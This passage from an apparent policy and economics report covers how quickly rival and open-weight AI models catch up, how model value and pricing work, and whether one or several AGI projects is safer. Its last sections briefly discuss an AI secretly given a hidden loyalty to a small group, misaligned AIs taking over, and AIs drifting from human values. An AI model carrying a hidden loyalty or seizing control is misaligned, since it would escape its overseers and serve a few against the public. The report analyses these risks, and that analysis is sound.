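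Open-weight models took longer to catch up. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* named GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model and placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so this matches it to the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

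Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April 2026, so the trend would reach its level in November. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview around May or June 2027. They could match it sooner if they make a jump of their own, but AISI says its measurements don't predict whether they will.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep such skills away from attackers. That was too pessimistic about the best skills, but attackers don't always need the best. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The restriction gave defenders several months' warning of what Mythos Preview could do, but a weaker model that anyone can download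 may be enough to break into an out-of-date computer.

### What helps rivals catch up

Published methods spread quickly. In September 2025, DeepSeek released its own version of sparse attention, an older technique that saves computation by processing only the most relevant parts of a long text. *GLM-5 Scales Up* explains that DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai used this version in GLM-5, which came out less than five months later.

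A follower may not need to train a model from scratch. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was two months old. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that all the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. The Frontier Model Forum warns of a rise in "adversarial distillation", in which developers distill a model against its owner's wishes. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among several pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A wider gap after the crackdown would suggest that distillation had been keeping it narrow, although tighter chip supplies could also widen it.

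Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most language models. Shazeer left for OpenAI 22 months later. The price suggests how much Google valued his knowledge, but it can't be converted into months of lead.

Theft is even harder to measure, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case is evidence that valuable secrets get out, but it doesn't show that theft explains why Chinese models are only months behind.

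Buying hardware can bring a newcomer close to the frontier. xAI was founded in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 almost equalled OpenAI's o3. Epoch estimates that xAI used about eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. But xAI didn't stay that close to the frontier. OpenAI had passed Grok 4.6's score six months before xAI released the model in August 2026.

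Catching up can also take much less computation than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation used to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release.

### What protects a lead

A developer can slow some of this down by keeping its methods secret and its best model private. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, which is one advantage Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos Preview, whatever its reasons.

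*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that computing power protects a lead in two ways. It lets a developer train better models, and it makes a finished model more effective at complex attacks. AISI's test supports the second point, since Mythos Preview got further through the simulated network when it had more computation. A rival with an equally good model but fewer chips would still be at a disadvantage.

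For this reason, IAPS wants the United States to maintain its controls on exports to China. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and four years later the best Chinese models are about three to seven months behind on most general measures. The controls have not produced a lead of several years. They may still have lengthened the lead, because nobody knows how small it would be if Chinese developers could buy as many chips as they wanted.

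### Leads that outsiders can't measure

All these estimates compare models that companies have released or allowed others to test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considers it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot do. American companies often spend months testing a model before they release it, and their Chinese competitors use those months to improve their own. The real lag between laboratories is

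internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose the leader tests its models for 60 days and the follower releases its own at once. A public lag of 93 days then means an internal lag of 153 days, or about five months. If both wait 60 days, the public figure is correct.

OpenAI's work in mathematics suggests how much a company can hold back. On 6 October 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model had no ECI score because the ECI includes only models with enough public benchmark results. The usual tests might not have revealed its advantage either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released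 weeks before, already scored 98% on the hardest tier of the very difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. That left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

At least one rival, Anthropic, also had a strong unreleased mathematical model. The day before OpenAI posted its manuscripts, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. But one important result is hard to compare with progress on 372 problems, and Anthropic might have had many others or none. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was six months ahead in mathematics or level with Anthropic unless somebody gives both models the same 4,000 problems.

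## When is the strongest model worth its price, and who keeps the profit?

Customers pay for finished work, so a model that leads by four months is worth more to them only if it does their own jobs better. Suppose two models could attempt the same job. The stronger one succeeds with probability p₁ and costs c₁, the weaker one succeeds with probability p₂ and costs c₂, and success is worth V to the customer. The stronger model is the better choice when

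(p₁ − p₂)V > c₁ − c₂

The left side is the value of the extra successes, and the right side is the extra cost.

### Freelance projects and routine jobs

We can put numbers into this formula with the benchmark from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms, in fields including architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. An AI agent gets the freelancer's original brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. A year later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

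The median project cost $200. If the customer would otherwise pay a freelancer that much, Fable 5.2's 20-point advantage over Opus 5.5 is worth 0.20 × $200 = $40 per attempt. The same calculation with the average project cost of $633 gives $127, but that is probably too high because AI agents have tended to succeed on the cheaper projects. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value. If the same pattern holds for Fable 5.2's extra successes, its advantage on an average project is worth about $60.

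Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million tokens of output, and $0.20 per million tokens that it has already processed and reads again. An attempt that uses a million tokens of new input, half a million of output and ten million of reread input therefore costs $8 + $20 + $2 = $30. On a $200 project, Fable 5.2's advantage over Opus 5.5 is worth $40, so it would be worth choosing even if Opus 5.5 were free. On a $100 project, the advantage is worth only $20, so a free Opus 5.5 would be the better choice.

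A customer could also give the job to both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and keep whichever result is good. If Astra completes only projects that Opus 5.5 also completes, the pair completes 21.3%. If they never succeed on the same project, the pair completes 42.1%, slightly more than Fable 5.2. If their successes are unrelated, the figure is about 38%, though the real figure is probably lower because some projects are easier for every model. We can't determine from the two models' separate scores whether the pair would come close to Fable 5.2 or barely improve on Opus 5.5 alone.

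The gap between Fable 5.2 and other models is also much smaller on most other tests. In Anthropic's results for computer use, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% and Opus 5.5 scores 87.2%. On business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2, 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work.

On a routine job that both models nearly always complete, the stronger model's advantage almost disappears. Suppose it sorts 99.5% of a shop's emails correctly, the weaker one sorts 99%, and each correctly sorted email is worth $1. The stronger model is worth half a cent more per email, so if it costs a cent more per email, the shop should use the weaker one. But an expensive model can be justified even on an easy job if each success is valuable enough. When a bank checks large payments, for example, each success might be worth $10,000, and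 the same half-point advantage would be worth $50 per payment.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs the customer only the price of the model. This is true if the customer sees that the work is bad and throws it away. A floor plan with a wall in the wrong place can do much more damage if a builder follows it. Let q be the chance of a failure that nobody notices, and L the loss it causes. An attempt is then worth

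pV − qL − c

The table applies this to a $200 project with an invented loss of $1,000 for each unnoticed failure.

| Model | Failures the customer misses | Freelancer's fee saved | Expected loss | Value before paying for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 1 in 10 | $82.60 | $58.70 | $23.90 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1 in 10 | $42.60 | $78.70 | −$36.10 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2 in 10 | $82.60 | $117.40 | −$34.80 |

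If the customer misses one failure in ten, Opus 5.5 isn't worth using even if it's free, while Fable 5.2 is worth up to $23.90. Unnoticed failures can therefore make a stronger model much more valuable. But a stronger model's bad work may also look more convincing, and if the customer misses two in ten of Fable 5.2's failures, it isn't worth using either.

Checking the work costs money too. The judges of the freelance projects took 11.4 minutes on average, which comes to $11.40 at $60 an hour. A customer who checks every attempt would spend about $28 on checking for each project Fable 5.2 completes and $54 for each Opus 5.5 completes, because more of Opus 5.5's attempts fail. Most customers would need longer, since the judges had the freelancer's finished work to compare with. Mazeika and colleagues found that many attempts failed because the agents couldn't check their own work. A model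 that reliably flagged its failed attempts would save customers money even if it completed no more projects than competing models.

### What the seller can charge

The buyer's formula also limits the price. If a rival offers the weaker model at c₂, the seller of the stronger one can charge a customer at most c₂ + (p₁ − p₂)V. The seller will often get much less, because all customers pay the same price per token even though V varies between them. A customer with a $5,000 project would gain $1,000 from Fable 5.2's 20-point advantage but might pay only $30 for the attempt.

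Anthropic's prices suggest that customers have kept a good part of the benefit of better models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 launched at about half the price of Claude Mythos Preview and twice the price of Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, which Anthropic launched next, was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's price of $10 for input and $50 for output, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the charge for rereading old input by 75%. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 for both input and output, yet completes more than twice as many of the freelance projects. Competition may explain these cuts, but Anthropic's models may also have become cheaper to run.

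Open-weight models hold prices down further, because companies that offer the same model can't charge much more than the cost of running it. The leader can then charge extra only for what its model does better than a free one that is some months behind. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Meta lost little by giving its Llama models away, because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to compete with the best models.

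In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach argues that several companies would probably reach AGI at about the same time and compete until its price fell close to the cost of running it. Drug companies would then profit by using it to find better drugs, and engineering firms by using it to design better materials, while the AGI's developers would keep little of the profit.

How far prices would fall depends on how the companies compete. If their systems are interchangeable and each can serve every customer, two companies are enough to push the price down to cost, because each can win the whole market by charging slightly less. But a company whose chips are all busy gains nothing by cutting its price. For such cases, economists often use a model of milder competition, in which each company decides how much to supply. Suppose a job costs $10 to run, and demand falls steadily as the price rises,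 reaching zero at $100. One supplier would then charge $55, two would charge $40, three $32.50, and ten about $18. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a similar model and finds that most of the change comes from going from one company to a few. A second and third developer of AGI would therefore matter far more to customers than an eleventh.

### Does it pay to be first?

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) identified three ways a company can benefit from entering a market first: it can stay ahead in technology, buy up scarce resources, or win customers who would find it hard to switch. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) adds network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Followers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's work, learn from its mistakes, and adopt newer technology while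 the pioneer is still committed to the old.

Pioneers often fail or lose their lead. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used old articles and books to identify the first company in each of 50 product categories. In the 36 categories they could analyse fully, 47% of the pioneers had failed, and only 11% still led. The pioneers' average market share was 10%. Earlier studies had put it at about 30%, partly because their data left out companies that had gone out of business. Those studies had also asked companies whether they were pioneers, and successful companies tend to remember themselves that way. MITS, for example, sold a personal computer before Apple did.

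Companies that led during a market's early growth did much better than its pioneers. Only 8% of these early leaders failed, and their average market share was 28%. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but Golder and Tellis selected them for their early success, so it is hard to say how much their timing helped. Some of the classifications are also disputable. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. The first company to build AGI would be similarly hard to classify, because it may be a late entrant to the AI market.

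Lieberman and Montgomery say that newer and better products easily overtake a pioneer when technology improves quickly and customers agree on what counts as quality. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* supports this with data from 36 product categories. Pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality than variety. Most of the market for AI agents looks bad for pioneers by these criteria, since nearly every customer wants fewer mistakes and a new model can be much better than one released a few months earlier.

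But a company can sometimes turn a series of short leads into a long one. Samsung did this in memory chips. At the start of each generation it had few competitors and could charge high prices, and it spent the profits on reaching the next generation first. An AI company could do the same if a three-month lead earned enough to pay for a large part of its next model. It could become dominant this way without an intelligence explosion or a single unbeatable product, but it would need large profits early in each generation, and frequent price cuts make those harder to earn.

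### Customers who stay with a weaker model

A company can lose its technical lead and still keep the commercial lead it created, as OpenAI, the pioneer in chatbots, has done. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI. Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, had another 30%, and Google had 7%. A year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. By the time ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, it no longer had the best model, so Dubach attributes its user numbers to its early start and its brand.

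Switching costs may explain part of this. Suppose a better model would save a company $1 on each job, but adapting and testing the company's software would cost $100,000. The company would recover that cost only after 100,000 jobs. If it does 20,000 jobs a month and the new model stays ahead for three and a half months, it will do only 70,000 jobs before an even better model arrives. The company might sensibly stay with its old supplier, even if that supplier never has the best model.

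People disagree about how large switching costs are. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that businesses that build on large AI models all complain about them. Dubach thinks they are low, because an application can move between models according to price and performance without its users noticing. Both could be right about different customers. A firm that only needs summaries can change models in an afternoon, but a hospital might have to repeat months of safety tests. The large cloud companies also make switching easier by selling competing models side by side. Fable 5.2, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company that already buys computing from one of them doesn't need a new supplier to try it.

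Market share is a poor measure of a company's power to raise prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, notes, citing earlier research, that a company may have a large share because it is more efficient. A company with 60% of the market can't charge much more than its rivals if customers can leave within a week.

Revenue figures can also be misleading, because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. One developer might report $100 of revenue and another $80 for the same sale. Comparing their headline figures through 2026 can therefore exaggerate or hide a real difference in sales. Neither figure is profit, since the developer must still pay for chips, staff and training its next model.

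### Who profits from an invention?

Inventors often fail to profit from what they invent. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece uses the case of the British company EMI and its medical scanner to explain why. The scanner used X-rays to produce cross-sections of the body, and it was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and had left the business by the eighth year.

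Who keeps the profit depends largely on how easily others can copy the invention. If patents or secrecy protect it well, the inventor has time to improve the design and build a business. If they don't, competitors can try their own versions until the industry settles on one design. After that, companies compete mainly on price, and most of the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell the product, such as factories, distribution and customer support. These "complementary assets", as Teece calls them, matter most when they are specialised, because the inventor can't easily get them elsewhere.

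An AI developer can keep its model's weights secret, but rivals have usually reached the same level of ability within months. By Teece's argument, much of the profit from AI is therefore likely to go to the owners of complementary assets, such as chips, cloud computing, customer relationships and private data. Nvidia had about 98% of the market for data centre graphics chips in early 2024, according to an estimate Korinek and Vipra cite. It supplied all the leading AI developers while they competed fiercely with one another.

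Suppose a model and the chips it runs on can together do work worth $100, and neither is worth anything alone. If five developers need chips from one supplier, the supplier can make them bid against each other and keep most of the $100. If one developer can choose among five chip suppliers, the developer keeps most of it. If there is only one developer and one supplier, they have to bargain over the split. Who keeps the profit from AGI therefore depends on how many companies can build it and how many can supply each of the things it needs.

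### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. This can happen when a product is very expensive to develop and cheap to supply. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 10 cents per job to run, and customers want ten billion jobs done. A single supplier's average cost per job is 10 cents for training plus 10 cents for running, or 20 cents. If five companies each train a similar model and share the market equally, each spreads its $1 billion over only two billion jobs, and the average cost rises to 60 cents.

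In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly for this reason. They pointed out that one general model can serve many industries, so a company that has trained it for one use can enter others cheaply. They expected fierce competition among less capable models, which more companies could afford to train. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals.

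By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra had revised the paper and described fierce competition at the frontier too. The leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding. Economies of scale persisted but had not yet produced a monopoly.

Korinek and Vipra still think the market could tip towards one company or a few. In many online platform markets, companies endured years of competition and heavy losses in the hope of outlasting their rivals. Most gave up, and the survivors could then charge monopoly prices. If AI follows the same pattern, today's low prices may not last.

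The number of companies that can stay at the frontier depends on whether training costs or income grow faster. Suppose AI companies together have $60 billion a year left after paying to run their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. That income supports six companies. If training costs triple while income doubles, each company needs $30 billion out of a total of $120 billion, which supports only four. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, so tripling is a realistic rate. Income would have to grow as fast to support the same number of companies.

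Learning from its users could also strengthen the leader, but Korinek and Vipra regard this as a fairly small effect, because most improvement comes from other sources. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that usage data can help a follower more than the leader if each extra conversation improves a model less than the one before. Ordinary network effects are weaker still, because a ChatGPT account, unlike a telephone, is hardly more useful when other people have one too.

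They worry more about the feedback loop in AI research, which could leave nobody able to compete with the leader even if the other barriers were low. The case for a lasting monopoly in AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI research speeds itself up, because economies of scale alone have so far left room for several companies.

### Partners and investors

No AI company has everything it needs, which is the main economic objection to stories in which one company makes all the important decisions about AGI and keeps nearly all the gains. An AI company must raise money from investors, rent or build data centres, buy chips, and find firms that can fit its AI into the way a hospital or a car factory already works. Each of these partners can ask for a share of the profit or a say in how the company behaves. A company that spends all its income on computing must keep raising money from investors,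 who will want to see paying customers. That could force it to shift chips from research to serving customers, which would slow any intelligence explosion.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how much influence a partner can have. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion by late 2024 and was at one point OpenAI's only cloud provider. It was also developing models that could compete with OpenAI's. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. But OpenAI also had some power, and in October 2024 it asked new investors not to invest in its rivals.

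This argument is stronger about who keeps the profit than about how many AI suppliers there will be. A single AI company could have thousands of partners and still be the only source of AGI. It might even use them to keep competitors out, for example by signing exclusive contracts with the best cloud companies. Partners also lose influence if they have no other AI developer to work with. And if AGI can do the work of the consultants and engineers who now adapt AI to each business, the company will need fewer of them, although it will still need chips and electricity.

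### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer can use its best model instead of selling access to it. Competition limits the price of access to what the model adds beyond the next best one, but a developer that does the work itself can try to keep the full value of that work. Suppose its model could design a drug worth $1 billion, and a rival's model would be slightly less likely to succeed. A drug company would pay the developer only for the better chance of success, but the developer could design the drug itself and own it.

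The developer would then face the problem that defeated EMI. It would need laboratories, clinical trials, regulatory approval and a sales force, all of which drug companies already have. Vipra and Korinek make a similar point about health care, where a provider already has its patients' treatment records and OpenAI would have to buy such data. Keeping a model in-house is therefore most attractive for work that needs few other assets, such as writing software or trading shares.

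Restricting access is also attractive when a model is worth more to a user whose competitors don't have it. Suppose a trading model would earn $50 million for one bank if no other bank had it, but only $2 million for each of ten banks if they all did. Selling it to all ten would bring in at most $20 million. The developer would do better to use the model for its own trading or sell it to a single bank for up to $50 million. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra note that this put them ahead of their competitors. A developer could charge for such early access.

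The most valuable internal use may be AI research. Suppose a company could earn $5 million a day by selling its new model, but keeps it private for 60 days and uses the chips for research instead. It gives up $300 million. If the research lets it release its next model 30 days earlier, and each day added to its lead is worth $12 million, it gains $360 million and ends up $60 million ahead. If rivals are also speeding up and its lead grows by only 20 days, it gains $240 million and ends up $60 million behind.

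Customers would notice little at first. They would still choose among the models on sale, whose prices and market shares could look as competitive as before. But the best model they could buy would no longer be close to the best AI in existence, and the company that owned that AI could use it to enter their industries and compete with them.

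## Would one AGI project be worth more to society than several?

The only supplier of AGI could earn far more than one of five competitors, but much of the extra profit would come at its customers' expense, so it is a poor reason for society to want a single project. The usual reason is safety. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control.

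In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar considered what would happen if all Western AGI projects merged, or if all but the leader shut down. Either would need a lot of help from the US government. Only one organisation would then do the initial training of the most capable models, though it might let other companies adapt and sell them. They were very unsure whether having one project would be good, but their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

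### What a single project could do better

A company a few months ahead of four rivals may lose its lead if it stops to test its AI. A single Western project could stop without worrying about Western competitors. Davidson and Hadshar expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams within one project might still race each other and regulation could slow down separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and customers want AI that does what they ask. A commenter on their post doubted this and had seen no such "race to the top" in the previous year.

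A merged project could also pool computing power. In Ryan Greenblatt's model of AI research, five times as many chips for experiments would roughly double the pace of software progress. This could help safety, because a larger lead over China would let the project slow down later. With a twelve-month lead, it could spend six months testing an AI before making it superhuman and still be ahead, which would be impossible with a three-month lead. But politicians who had merged the projects to beat China might find it hard to approve such a pause.

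Security would probably improve too. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could give it the best protection available. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might start earlier and be more determined. A very large project also has more employees to bribe and more buildings to guard. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think a merger is more likely to stop terrorists and other minor thieves from stealing AI models than to stop China, which would have the skill to steal them and a stronger reason to try.

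Finally, inspectors would have only one organisation to watch, and an order to stop would apply to all Western development at once.

### What society could lose

Someone who wanted to abuse the project's power could give the same order. Several projects would each have to sell good AI to keep their customers, which would give the public access to it, but a single project could keep its best AI for itself. A single project would also become closer to the government, because a president has limited time and could give one project all the time that five would have to share.

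Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single AGI project could lead to a coup and a permanent dictatorship. Someone inside the project might give its AI a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve a small group. Rival companies have experts who could discover this and a strong incentive to expose it. In a merged project, those experts would be colleagues of the people they needed to expose. But fierce competition could also help conspirators by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip the usual checks.

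Even an honest project would have to decide how its AI answers moral and political questions, and people who disliked its choices would have no comparable system to switch to. Davidson and Hadshar think this would make humanity less likely to explore many kinds of future before settling on one. A dangerous fault in the project's model would also expose every hospital and bank that used it, and there would be no independently trained system of similar quality to replace the model or check its work.

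Good design could reduce some of these dangers. The law could bar the project from political lobbying and from investing in media companies, and many firms could compete to sell its AI. But a monopoly that broke its own rules would not lose customers to competitors, so somebody would have to enforce the rules. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become extremely powerful.

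Rival states would also react. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. The American lead could then stay the same or shrink. Root finds that adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to his model of the race between the two countries makes the race less stable.

### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

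In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that believe reaching AGI first would be enormously valuable but that AGI might cause a catastrophe. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

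A simplified example shows why having more competitors can give each firm a stronger incentive to cut safety. Suppose an industry has 100 researchers divided equally among its firms, each firm has half its researchers working on safety and half on speed, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the researchers working on speed. If there are two firms and one moves five people from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to 54.5%. If there are ten firms and one moves one person, its chance rises from 10% to 11.8%. Both firms give up a fifth of their safety staff, but the smaller firm's chance rises by about twice as much in proportion. If every firm does the same, no firm's chance improves and every firm's AI is less safe.

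The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. In larger markets, firms neglect safety so much that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet they still race. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and that of losing is −0.4 × 20 = −8. Each firm would rather win than lose, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

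The critical size also determines whether restricting chips helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a small market it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety. In a large market, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help, even though it adds a competitor, because a rival's commitment to go slowly lets private firms slow down too.

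Polborn had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). A single developer is again the safest there, but two are usually the most dangerous, and further competitors reduce the risk. The main reason is that any developer can cause the catastrophe, whether it wins or not. In the example above, cutting safety gains a firm 4.5 percentage points when it has one rival, but only 1.8 points when it has nine. If the danger to itself is just as great in both cases, the firm has less reason to take the risk when it has many rivals.

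Two is the worst number of projects only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. By the paper's formula for the temptation to take risks, four would be worst if the benefit were ten times the harm. People who fear extinction presumably think its harm would exceed anything they could gain by winning. If so, this model is a problem for the proposal to merge all Western projects, since the most likely result is one American project racing against one Chinese project.

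### How much is second place worth?

Both models depend on how much better it is to win than to lose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make this explicit for two countries. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both are careful or both race, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either races, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Racing against a careful rival is worthwhile when

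(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The table uses invented values of A = 100, x = 0.2 and c = 10. It shows what a country can expect when second place is worth nothing and when it is worth 80.

| | B = 0, rival is careful | B = 0, rival races | B = 80, rival is careful | B = 80, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | 10 | 90 | 74 |
| Race | 70 | 40 | 86 | 80 |

If second place is worth nothing, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma: racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 40 each instead of 50. If second place is worth 80, a country does better to be careful as long as its rival is careful too. With these figures, mutual caution becomes stable when second place is worth two-thirds as much as first. A higher cost can also make it stable. If c were 40, mutual caution would be stable even if second place were worth nothing.

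*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar argument about the chance of losing control of a superhuman AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, two countries that trusted each other to pause would both have reason to do so once that chance exceeded 10%.

Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter the race. In Tan's model, two developers are close to launching AGI, and each compares launching first with letting the other do so. Tan assumes that second place is worth roughly nothing, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. A catastrophe would hurt both developers equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

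Suppose a launch costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 200. A developer would rather launch than let its rival do so if a safe AGI is worth more than 12.5. But it can expect to gain from launching only if a safe AGI is worth more than 62.5, and the two developers together can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 112.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region". If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the region extends from 12.5 to 112.5.

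These two models contradict each other less than they seem to. In the table, if the rival is racing, racing beats holding back by 30 when second place is worth nothing and by 6 when it is worth 80, and how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't change either figure. Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens if the rival holds back, while Tan assumes the rival will launch. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore keep a race from starting, but it can't stop a developer that is sure its rival is about to launch.

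In Tan's model, too, developers race less recklessly if the loser gets a share of the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive 44% for the developers to wait as long as they should. A smaller first-mover advantage therefore weakens the case for a single project, both because less of the value depends on being first and because developers have less reason to race.

### One bad AI or one good one?

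Another argument for a single project applies even if projects don't race. The commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are aligned AIs, whose goals fit with human interests, and others are misaligned, so each additional project is another draw. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned AI, five projects have about a 23% chance of producing at least one.

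Davidson replied that one good project might save the rest by sharing a solution to alignment or showing other developers convincing evidence that their methods were dangerous. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. The outcome then depends on whether the good AIs can contain the bad ones. The commenter thought they couldn't, because people are easy to kill or threaten, and an aligned AI that arrived three months earlier would have little time to protect them. Davidson thought that for the next few years a good project would help more than a bad one would harm, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design weapons that could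 end the world.

The projects wouldn't be fully independent, since they use similar methods and hire each other's researchers. If all five relied on the same flawed method, they would probably fail together. The extra projects would then add less risk than in the urn example, but also less chance that one of them would succeed.

A world with many AIs of similar power would allow people to learn from their mistakes. If the first AGI turned out badly but couldn't take over, its developers and their rivals could study what went wrong and improve the next ones. Alignment has progressed this way so far. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align GPT-4 without seeing it or anything like it, but several years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked fairly well. A single project could also learn from a series of weaker models, but it would have only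 one chance if its first really powerful AI could prevent further attempts.

But over a longer period, competition between many AIs could undo the progress. Suppose one group of AIs reinvests everything it produces and doubles in size every year. Another group spends a tenth of its output on helping people and grows 90% a year. If they start at the same size, the first group will be 13 times as large after 50 years. Some AIs might also drift away from human values as they learned from one another. Repeated attempts help make individual AIs safe, but people would still need a way to stop the less helpful ones from gradually taking over.

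### One project run by several countries

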